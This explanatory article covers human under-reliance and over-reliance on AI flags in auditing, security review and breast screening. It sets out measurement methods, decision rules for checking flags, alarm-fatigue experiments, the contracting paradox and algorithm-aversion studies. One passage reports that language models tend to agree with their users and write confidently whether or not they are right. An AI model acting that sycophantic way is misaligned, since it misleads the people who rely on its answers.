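# Under-reliance on AI in oversight and verification work

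## What under-reliance is and how it is measured

Under-reliance on AI means rejecting or underweighting an AI output that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. Over-reliance is the opposite error, accepting an AI output that is wrong. Both terms come from research on how people make decisions with AI advice. Both errors matter for auditors, security reviewers, radiologists and staff who watch alarms, because AI systems now send many of them flags. A flag is a warning that an item, such as a scan, a transaction, a piece of code or another AI system's action, has a problem. A dismissal is a human decision to take no action on a flag. The same errors can occur wherever humans may overrule the warnings of an AI overseer, an AI system that checks the work of people or other AI systems.

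Breast screening is a well-documented example. In the British programme, two people read each mammogram. If they disagree (or, at some centres, if either wants to recall the woman for tests), further readers arbitrate. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with a Google system on past scans from 45,602 women, whose actual care was long past, so no patient was harmed. They had 22 professional readers arbitrate in pairs, and compared the decisions with 39 months of medical follow-up. The pairs overruled the system's recall of 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found the cancer in 13 of these women. Another 28 were diagnosed through symptoms before the next screen, and 52 at the next screen, three years later. The pairs also overruled 2,307 of the system's 3,124 recalls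 of women without cancer.

| | Human accepts the AI output | Human rejects the AI output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means telling correct AI outputs from incorrect ones and acting accordingly. Overruling the AI on the 93 cancers was under-reliance, while overruling it on 2,307 false alarms was appropriate. The pairs let the other 817 false alarms stand, which counts as over-reliance, although the first human reader may have wanted some of those recalls too.

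Even when the AI system correctly flagged a woman with cancer, it sometimes marked the wrong location. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and the system had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. A pair who looked at the marked spot, found nothing there and dismissed the flag had reacted sensibly to what was on the screen. In 24 other women the system marked only the cancer, and those dismissals are harder to excuse.

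### Distrust, aversion and justified doubt

Under-reliance is a behaviour, whereas distrust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A person can also trust an adviser in general but judge a particular piece of advice mistaken. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Because attitude and behaviour are only loosely related, a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for counting how often people follow the advice.

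Algorithm aversion is narrower than distrust. It means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person. Algorithm appreciation is the reverse, and experiments have found both. To demonstrate aversion, an experimenter has to hold the advice fixed and change only its supposed source. Someone who ignores everybody's advice equally will under-rely on a good AI system without being averse to algorithms.

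People can also under-rely on an AI system because it gave them reason to doubt its answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles and then showed them answers from a simulated AI system, each labeled high, medium or low confidence. For people whose first answer was wrong, they compared the odds of rejecting correct advice with the odds of accepting it. They call this ratio conservatism bias, and a value above 1 means rejection was more common. The ratio was 0.53 when correct advice was labeled high confidence and 5.96 when it was labeled low confidence. Judged item by item, the participants under-relied heavily on the low-confidence answers, but they were also using the labels as intended.

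The remedy depends on these distinctions. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the screening study, Xi and Golden (2026) respond to the 93 overruled cancers by calling for research on building trust among experts and on explaining AI results better. More trust might have kept some of the 24 cleanly marked cancers from being overruled. For the 36 with marks in the wrong place, fixing the system is the more obvious remedy.

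### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far the person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the advice and the first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an auditor expects a bank to lose $10 million on bad loans, an AI system estimates $14 million, and the auditor settles on $11 million. The weight of advice is (11 − 10) / (14 − 10) = 0.25. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it fully would give 1. If the advice matches the auditor's first estimate, the measure is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

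The formula doesn't include the true value, so a weight of 0.25 counts as under-reliance only relative to some standard of how accurate the two estimates are. If neither source tends to be too high or too low and their errors are unrelated, the weight on the AI system's estimate that minimises the expected squared error is the person's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. With typical errors of $2 million for the auditor and $1 million for the AI system, that weight is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so an auditor who regularly moves only 0.25 of the way to the AI system's estimate is failing to use useful information.

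### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

For yes-or-no judgements, Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates. They too record the person's answer before and after the advice. They leave out every item on which the person's first answer matched the advice, because a match does not show whether the person relied on the AI system.

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice after an initial error / all items with an initial error and correct advice

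relative self-reliance = correct answers kept against wrong advice / all items with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a code reviewer judges 100 changes and then sees an AI system's verdicts. On 20 changes she was wrong and the system was right, and she switches to the system's verdict on 8 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 8/20, or 40%, and the other 12 are cases of under-reliance. On 10 changes she was right and the system was wrong, and she keeps her verdict on 9 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 90%. Neither measure includes the 70 changes on which she and the system initially agreed.

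Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 online participants who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. When participants who saw only the AI system's advice were wrong and the advice was right, they switched to it just 29.59% of the time. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 71.87% of the time. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI system's verdict. This group switched to correct advice more often, 38.87% of the time, but did not differ significantly in how often it kept correct answers. Other experiments find over-reliance instead. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants tended to follow the AI system even when it was wrong. Those who deliberated longer rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice.

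The 29.59% in the hotel-review result is a fair measure of how often participants missed corrections, but it does not establish that they used the AI system less than they should have. The researchers chose the reviews so that the system was right on exactly half of them, while participants in the plain-advice group were right on 55.5% when working alone. A participant who could not tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore it all, and would then have scored 0% on the first rate.

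### Relying too little and relying on the wrong items

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address this by asking what a rational decision-maker would have done with the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI recommendation | AI recommendation ≠ own recommendation)

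The rational decision-maker knows how likely each side is to be right, given everything visible about the item, and picks the side with the higher expected payoff. A person under-relies if their γ is below the rational γ. But a person can have exactly the right γ and still do badly, by accepting the advice on the wrong items. To separate these problems Guo and colleagues compare four scores. R₀ comes from always siding with the AI or always with the human, whichever is better on average. R is the rational decision-maker's score. Rᵐ is the best score anyone could reach at the person's actual reliance level, and B is what the person actually scored. Then:

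reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

In an invented example, an auditor and an AI system disagree about whether each of 100 transactions is faulty, so one of them is right every time. Sixty are routine payments, on which the system is right 80% of the time. Forty involve unusual contracts, on which it is right 30% of the time. Always siding with the system gives 48 + 12 = 60 correct decisions and always siding with the auditor gives 40, so R₀ = 60. The rational course is to follow the system on payments and the auditor on contracts, which gives R = 48 + 28 = 76 at a reliance level of 60%.

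Suppose the auditor now accepts the system's verdict on 30 payments and 10 contracts, picked without regard to which verdicts are right. Her reliance level is 40%, so she under-relies, and her expected score is B = 54, which is lower than if she had accepted every verdict. If she had accepted 40 verdicts on payments and none on contracts, she would have scored Rᵐ = 64. Her reliance loss is therefore (76 − 64) / 16 = 0.75, and her discrimination loss is (64 − 54) / 16, or about 0.63.

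Urging this auditor to accept more would address only the first loss. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions and found that participants relied on the AI slightly too much, but that this barely reduced their performance. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Explanations do not necessarily help people choose better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more, and the increase did not differ measurably between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

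The method requires the person's own answer on every item, the true answer, and enough similar items to estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. When every item is a different text, the rational score is easy to overestimate, and Guo and colleagues can only give upper and lower bounds for it.

### What accuracy figures and decision logs conceal

The most common measure, the accuracy of final decisions, is simpler than any of these. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance as a separate measure, though 10 used relative AI reliance. Definitions also vary. If a person and an AI system both start out wrong and the person stays wrong, the older convention counts this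 as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' scheme excludes it.

Accuracy hides under-reliance because the gains from following good advice and the losses from following bad advice cancel. In the hotel-review experiment, accuracy in the plain-advice group went from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it, so the advice appeared to have little effect. If the participants' errors were independent of the system's, good advice corrected about 6.6% of all answers and bad advice spoiled about 7.8%, a net loss close to the observed drop. On the same assumption, participants rejected correct advice that would have fixed almost another 16% of answers. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues more generally that researchers often confuse reliance with decision quality.

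The screening study shows the same pattern on a larger scale. After arbitration, screening with AI found 49.2% of all cancers, including those that surfaced later, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. Warren and colleagues rightly report that it was no worse. But of the cancers that later appeared between screens, the AI system or the first reader had flagged 32.4% before arbitration, and only 8.8% were still marked for recall afterward.

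A log of accept and reject decisions provides even less information. The arbitrating pairs dismissed 2,400 of the AI system's recalls, and 93 of those women (about 4%) had cancer. Nothing recorded on the day distinguishes those 93 dismissals from the other 2,307. If the researchers had treated the original screening result as the truth, they would have counted 13 of the 93 as mistakes and the other 80 as good judgement. Many workplace logs also omit the reviewer's opinion from before the flag appeared, which is needed to calculate both Schemmer and colleagues' rates and Guo and colleagues' losses.

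### What audit, security review and monitoring have in common

Real problems are rare in all three kinds of work, so even a useful system can be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag. A system's sensitivity is the share of real problems it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that point to a real problem. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a live trial in which an AI system flagged 1,345 scans for an additional review. Readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, a precision of 0.8% based on what is known so far. A reader who dismissed every flag would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed all 11 cancers.

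The truth also comes late, or never. An accounting error may surface years after the audit, if at all. In security the news often arrives from outside. In March 2023 the phone-software company 3CX learned that security tools were flagging its desktop app as malware and took no action for a week, according to Dissent (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action*. The company had not simply ignored the alert. Its chief executive's explanation, in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), was that staff had run the app through the scanning service VirusTotal, got an all-clear and concluded that the alert was mistaken. They grasped the extent of the breach only when the security firm CrowdStrike sent them the details. (Neither account describes the detector as AI.)

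A missed problem usually does far more harm than an unnecessary check. About 90% of the extra reviews in the live screening trial took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds, but a woman with cancer who isn't recalled may wait three years for her next scan.

Laboratory studies rarely reproduce these conditions. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants, and the AI advice in the hotel-review and logic-puzzle experiments was right exactly half the time. The rates of under-reliance found in these studies therefore can't be assumed to apply to a job in which one flag in a hundred is real.

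## When dismissing a correct AI output does harm, in theory

If one AI flag in a hundred is correct, a reviewer who dismisses that flag is wrong about that item, but checking all hundred might have cost more than missing the problem. Whether dismissals do harm therefore depends on the probability that a flag is correct (p), the cost of checking it (C) and the loss from a missed problem (L).

### The rule for checking a flag

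Suppose that a check always reveals whether the problem is real, and that finding a real problem prevents the whole loss. Checking costs C every time. Ignoring the flag costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. Checking is the cheaper choice when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

Flags are worth checking when the share that are real, p, exceeds C/L, where C is the burden of one check and L is the loss from a missed problem. If L is four times C, the threshold is 25%. If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 0.1%. Unreliable checks raise the threshold. If checks find only half of the real problems behind the flags, p has to exceed 2C/L. This matters when an AI system flags the right scan but marks the wrong spot, as in the British screening study.

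Discounting flags is a mistake only when it breaks this rule. Someone who rightly ignores a stream of poor flags will still dismiss some correct ones. Each of those dismissals is under-reliance on that item, but ignoring the whole stream still does more good than harm.

A reviewer can also act on a flag without checking it, such as by blocking a payment. If blocking a sound payment causes a loss of F, acting unchecked loses (1 − p)F on average, so checking first is worthwhile only if C is less than (1 − p)F. Checking is therefore best when p lies between C/L and 1 − C/F. If L and F are each four times C, the reviewer should ignore flags when p is below 25%, check them when p is between 25% and 75%, and block the payment without checking when p is above 75%. If no check is possible, the reviewer should act when pL exceeds (1 − p)F.

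### The same habit before and after an update

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are faulty. It flags 90 of the faulty items and 5% of the 9,900 sound ones. An update then cuts the false flags to 1% of the sound items and changes nothing else. Assume that missing one fault is as bad as having to do four checks.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 90 |
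| False flags | 495 | 99 |
| Precision | 15% | 48% |
| Cost of checking every flag | 585 | 189 |
| Loss prevented (90 × 4) | 360 | 360 |
| Net gain from checking | −225 | +171 |

Before the update, a reviewer who ignores every flag saves the equivalent of 225 checks. If she keeps ignoring them after the update, she wastes the equivalent of 171 checks. She dismisses 90 correct flags in both periods, so a count of them would show no change.

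The result depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a check. Before the update, the reviewer has to check 6.5 flags to find one fault (585/90), and afterwards 2.1 (189/90). The update reverses the right policy only if a miss is between 2.1 and 6.5 times as bad as a check. If it is more than 6.5 times as bad, ignoring the flags was wrong from the start. The live breast-screening trial described above is an extreme case. Readers had to review about 122 flagged scans for each cancer found, or about two hours' work at the average reading time, and they recalled four women without a known cancer for each woman with one. Most people would think finding a cancer is worth that effort.

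Precision also depends on how common faults are. With 200 faulty items instead of 100, the original system would produce 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, and its precision would rise to 27%, just above the threshold. With only 10 faulty items in 10,000, a system that flags nine of them needs a false-flag rate below 0.1% to reach a precision of 50%.

Some flags can be worth checking even when the average flag is not. Suppose that 185 of the original 585 flags have high scores and 60 of those are real, while only 30 of the other 400 are. If finding a real flag is worth four checks, checking the high-scoring flags brings a benefit worth 240 checks and takes 185. The best policy before the update would then have been to check those flags and ignore the rest, and a reviewer who dismissed everything would have been under-relying on the high-scoring flags.

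Someone who never checks flags also can't tell when they have become more accurate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a mathematical analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan, in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because they see the truth only for some items and don't experiment. In the example, checking an occasional sample would be enough to reveal the improvement. Of 20 flags, about 3 would be real before the update and 9 or 10 after it. While the system is still poor, checking 20 flags takes only about 8 checks' worth of effort more than it saves. The experiments on early errors address whether people in fact cling to first impressions of an AI system.

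A miss may also harm the reviewer and her employer to different degrees. Suppose a miss is as bad for the firm as the effort of ten checks, but only as bad for the reviewer, through blame or a lost bonus, as the effort of four. The firm's threshold for checking a flag is then 10%, and hers is 25%. Flags with a precision of 15% are therefore worth checking for the firm but not for her, and trusting the AI system more would not change that.

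### Why false alarms lead people to ignore real ones

When people can't tell real alarms from false ones, each false alarm makes all alarms seem less valuable. Psychologists call the result the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied it in four laboratory experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. Throughout the experiments, the system caught 80% of bad containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 90% by changing only how many containers were bad. Participants gained two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

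In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. With these payoffs, the best policy is to obey every alarm if precision is above 50% and none if it is below. At 70% and 90%, most people obeyed nearly every alarm. At 50% or less, 16 of 35 participants ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 3 obeyed nearly all, and the other 16 mixed the two responses. Mixing is worse than ignoring every alarm when precision is below 50%. At a precision of 30%, people who mixed obeyed 47% of alarms on average. If they chose which alarms to obey at random, they would be right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignored every alarm.

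Distrust does not seem to explain why people ignored alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed what appear to be the same 56 participants. People who perceived the alarms as more precise tended to respond to them more often (r = 0.65), and stated trust did not account for the link. Ignoring alarms also left more time for ordering supplies.

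In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm in about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even at 10% precision they checked most alarms, and they made the right decision on 98% of them. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking because it took time from the other task. Across the conditions with a precision of 50% or less, participants completed about 61 orders per round, compared with 75 in the first experiment, a loss worth roughly 21 points. Checking every alarm could gain only about 16 points over ignoring them all at 10% precision, but more than 50 at 30%, so most of this checking was worthwhile.

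Nearly doubling the time per check reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task had a larger effect. At 10% precision, participants again ignored most alarms, though at 30% they still mostly checked. Under a heavier workload, people give up more by checking, because they have more valuable uses for the time. The participants were students playing for small bonuses who knew the exact precision of their alarms, so the experiments are better evidence about the mechanism than about how often professionals ignore alarms.

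False alarms may also affect what people do when no alarm sounds. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, found this effect, but Manzey and colleagues did not.

Reviewers who don't have time to check every flag have to ignore some. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. If each check took five minutes, analysts would need more than 800 hours to find each alert linked to a real attack. It makes sense to start with the alerts most likely to be real or most harmful to miss. Ignoring all of them is reasonable only if nothing distinguishes one alert from another and other work would prevent more harm in the same time.

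### Who has to agree before anything happens

How much damage dismissals do depends on whether the AI system needs a human's consent. In a confirm-first arrangement, nothing happens until a person accepts the flag. If people look only at flagged items, then

share of problems caught = sensitivity × share of correct flags accepted

In an either-may-act arrangement, the AI system can respond to a problem on its own, for instance by holding a payment, and people can respond to any problem they find. Suppose the system flags 90% of problems, a person searching alone finds 70%, and their misses are independent. Together they catch 1 − (0.1 × 0.3) = 97%, whether or not the person believes the flags. The table shows how many of 100 problems each arrangement catches.

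| Correct flags accepted | Confirm-first, human looks only at flags | Confirm-first, human also searches | Either may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| 50% | 45 | 84 | 97 |
| 20% | 18 | 75 | 97 |
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 97 |

A person who rejects every flag but keeps searching is back at 70, the same as without the AI system. If the employer has dropped the independent search to save money, rejecting every flag is far worse than having no AI system.

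The last column assumes that nobody reverses the system's actions. If staff review a fifth of them and wrongly reverse 80% of the correct ones they see, the total falls from 97 to about 83, still well above 70. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team in a similar way. Flags that nobody reviews trigger an automatic response, and the share of attacks stopped falls as analysts review more flags. According to the paper, this result depends on the automatic response working. If the response fails or an attacker learns to exploit it, more human review becomes worthwhile.

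The drawback of letting the AI system act alone is that it also acts on its false flags. With the 10,000 items above, it would catch 27 faults that the human misses, but before the update it would also act on 495 sound items, or about 18 for each extra fault caught. After the update, that ratio falls to just under 4. Acting on this many sound items may be acceptable if the action is to hold a payment for an hour, but not if it is to shut down a hospital network.

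Manzey and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for alarms that people can't check. If precision is above 50%, they suggest automating the response, since people would obey nearly every alarm anyway. If precision is lower but misses are far more harmful than false alarms, they recommend binding orders to respond every time, which keep a human in the role but remove their discretion to dismiss an alarm. Airline pilots are already under such an order for collision-avoidance alarms.

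Another possibility is to split the work by how confident the AI is. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy it identified automates the cases where the AI is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on those cases added almost nothing.

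### The case for worrying more about over-reliance

All of this assumes that the human keeps working. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that paying people to check AI becomes more expensive as the AI gets better, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

The reasoning is simple. Suppose a worker receives a payment R for each correct output, and the AI system is wrong with probability ε. A careful check costs the worker effort worth c and always catches an error. Checking raises her expected pay by only εR, since the output was probably correct anyway. She will therefore check only if

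R ≥ c/ε

If each check costs a reviewer $1 of effort, the reward R must be at least $10 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. Nearly all of this money compensates her for checking work that the AI got right.

The firm may then give up on checks that are worth making. Suppose the error rate is 1% and checking costs $1 of effort per item. Checking everything then costs $100 of effort for each error caught, so it is worthwhile if an error does more than $100 of damage. But the firm has to pay $100 per item, or $10,000 per error caught, so it saves money by letting errors through when each does between $100 and $10,000 of damage. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might instead delay adopting the AI system, rely on it entirely, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

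*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any rule that pays only for accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as ε approaches zero. This includes random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other workers. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the required payment grows at least as fast as 1/ε, though under other rules it may grow more slowly. The proof assumes that the firm can't fine workers for mistakes.

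Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the AI's outputs. If the firm secretly corrupts 5% of the outputs and pays $20 for each planted error caught, checking an item earns the worker $1 on average, enough to cover her effort. The firm pays about $1 per item however accurate the AI is. This works in theory if workers can't recognise the planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues tested it only on simulated workers who behave as the model assumes. Planting errors might also encourage under-reliance. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time on its own, the worker sees wrong outputs about 6% of the time, and she may come to doubt the correct ones.

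Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar result without assuming bias or misplaced trust. In their model, a worker chooses whether to do a task herself or give it to an AI system, and how carefully to check the result. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so raising accuracy from 65% to 95% cuts that benefit to a seventh. One worker can then check carefully while a colleague who is only slightly worse at detecting errors doesn't check at all.

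There is some field evidence for the loss of effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés, and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and assessed applications less accurately than those with the worse one, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by Susan Athey and colleagues, who conclude that leaving decisions to people can be worthwhile even when the AI decides better, because it keeps them attentive. This counts against letting the AI act alone. In the table above, a human who stops searching under an either-may-act arrangement lowers the total from 97 to 90.

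People who stop doing a task may also lose the skill to check it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models them as learning mainly from cases in which the AI fails, so a better AI gives them less practice. If they learn and forget at equal rates and the AI fails on 10% of cases, they have to work through 91% of cases themselves to keep their skill constant. That figure depends on rates that are hard to measure.

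*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-reliance should become a central concern of research on language models. These models write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, and tend to agree with their users. When many institutions use the same model, they can all make the same mistake at once. A search of 1,339 reported AI incidents in the paper found that over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of them over the past decade. This is weak evidence that over-reliance is more common than under-reliance. A lawyer who files invented citations makes the news, but when an analyst dismisses a correct warning, the result is usually treated as a security failure and not reported as an AI incident.

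Over-reliance and under-reliance can also lead to each other. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers, notes that mistakes caused by over-reliance can eventually make people lose trust in AI.

### When each error costs more

When an AI system flags problems, a reviewer who ignores it misses the problems that only the system would have caught. A reviewer who checks every flag but stops searching for herself misses the problems that only she would have caught. The difference between these losses is the system's sensitivity minus her own, because problems that both would catch are caught either way. In the example where the system's sensitivity is 90% and hers is 70%, ignoring the system misses 27 problems in 100, and relying on it for the search misses 7. If the system's sensitivity were only 40%, the losses would be 12 and 42. This comparison leaves out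 the time and effort of checking flags.

Few people go to either extreme, so how often each error happens matters too. With the better system, someone who dismisses 5% of the 90 correct flags and never searches for problems herself misses 4.5 problems through under-reliance and 7 through over-reliance. Ignoring every flag would do more harm than never searching, but occasionally dismissing one can do less.

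The contracting paradox matters less here than it first appears to. As AI improves, people stop checking, but there is also less for them to find. If the system's sensitivity rises to 99%, giving up the human search loses at most 1 problem in 100, while ignoring the flags still loses about 30. Over-reliance remains the greater danger if the rare misses are much worse than the ordinary ones. This is plausible in security, where attackers look for whatever the system fails to detect, and in any field where one undetected fault can affect every user of the same system. Over-reliance is also the greater danger when the AI produces finished work, such as a legal brief or code, because its errors then take effect unless someone catches them.

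Reducing the time or effort a check takes helps with both errors. It lowers the threshold C/L at which a flag deserves attention, and it lowers the payment c/ε needed to keep people checking. Cachon makes the second point in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, recommending anything that makes inspection faster or easier. A flag that gives the exact location of the suspected fault and the reason for suspecting it makes checking easier if the location is right.

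## Experiments on whether people discount advice because it comes from a machine

A reviewer may dismiss a correct flag because a machine raised it, or because she gives too little weight to anyone's advice. Having a colleague pass on the finding might help in the first case but would not in the second.

The idea that people resist machine advice is older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than human judges did. For decades, most of the evidence that people distrust algorithms came from anecdotes about experts who were sceptical of such results. Two influential sets of experiments, published in 2015 and 2019, seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether people resist advice from algorithms.

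### Abandoning a better forecaster after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In three, the task was to predict how business students had performed relative to their classmates, using application data such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, the task was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

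The first experiment had four groups. One group made forecasts for 15 students and, after each, saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result. A second saw only the model's forecasts and the results, a third saw only their own forecasts and the results, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then made a single choice of whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

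The model was the better choice in every group. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. For people who saw both forecasters compared with people who never saw the model, the reported statistics imply an effect size (correlation) of about 0.38 in the first experiment but only 0.12 and 0.15 on the airline task.

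Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. This group was also less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

In the first experiment, people who had seen the model make errors still overestimated its accuracy. People who had seen no forecasts thought the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time and that they would do so 37% of the time. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own estimated 37% and 32%. Judging from the bonuses, the true figures were about 18% and 14%. Seeing the errors therefore made people's estimates of the model more accurate, and on average they still rated it above themselves. But across the experiments, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human, as did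 most of those who had equal confidence in both. The mistake cost them little, since choosing the model in the first experiment would have raised the average bonus from $1.38 to $1.78.

Participants also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That is a fair view of a fixed formula, but not of an AI system that its developer keeps updating.

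### Giving more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people the same advice under different labels. The advice was usually an average of many people's earlier estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to those people or to an algorithm. The table shows the average weight of advice under each label. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

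| Task | People | Human label | Algorithm label | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photo | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.76 (calculated from the test statistic) |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Guess a person's weight, university sample | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

In all four experiments, people moved further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but people had given it about 0.11 less.

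People can favour an algorithm's advice over a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants would have been most accurate if they had moved about halfway towards the person's estimate and nearly all the way towards the algorithm's. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, which were 0.26 and 0.66 below the ideal.

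The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had seen no errors, either preferred the model or were indifferent. Participants in the label experiments also received no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. Seeing an algorithm fail seems to matter more than knowing that it is an algorithm. But Logg and colleagues also cite earlier work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an "expert system" after seeing it err. Neither paper varied when the errors occurred, which is a question for the experiments on early errors.

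Whether people choose an algorithm's forecast also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without feedback and asked 403 people to choose which forecast would determine their bonus. The algorithm was the choice of 88% when the alternative was another participant's forecast and 66% when it was their own. A reviewer judging an AI's flag usually faces the second kind of choice, because rejecting the flag means trusting her own judgement.

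### Averages from hundreds of experiments

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people on how consumers respond to AI compared with humans. The average effect was d = −0.21, a small preference for humans. At that average, a randomly chosen person dealing with an AI would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person dealing with a human about 44% of the time.

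The average conceals enormous variation. According to the researchers' online results, *Descriptive Statistics*, the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the reported spread, about a third of them favour AI. An average of −0.21 therefore says very little about how staff in a particular workplace will react. Some of the variation follows the features of the studies:

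| Feature of the study | Average d |
|---|---|
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 |
| Human alternative is an expert | −0.27 |
| Human alternative is not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| Legal and public safety uses | −0.45 |
| Investing and finance | −0.26 |
| Healthcare | −0.19 |
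| Operations and management | −0.12 |

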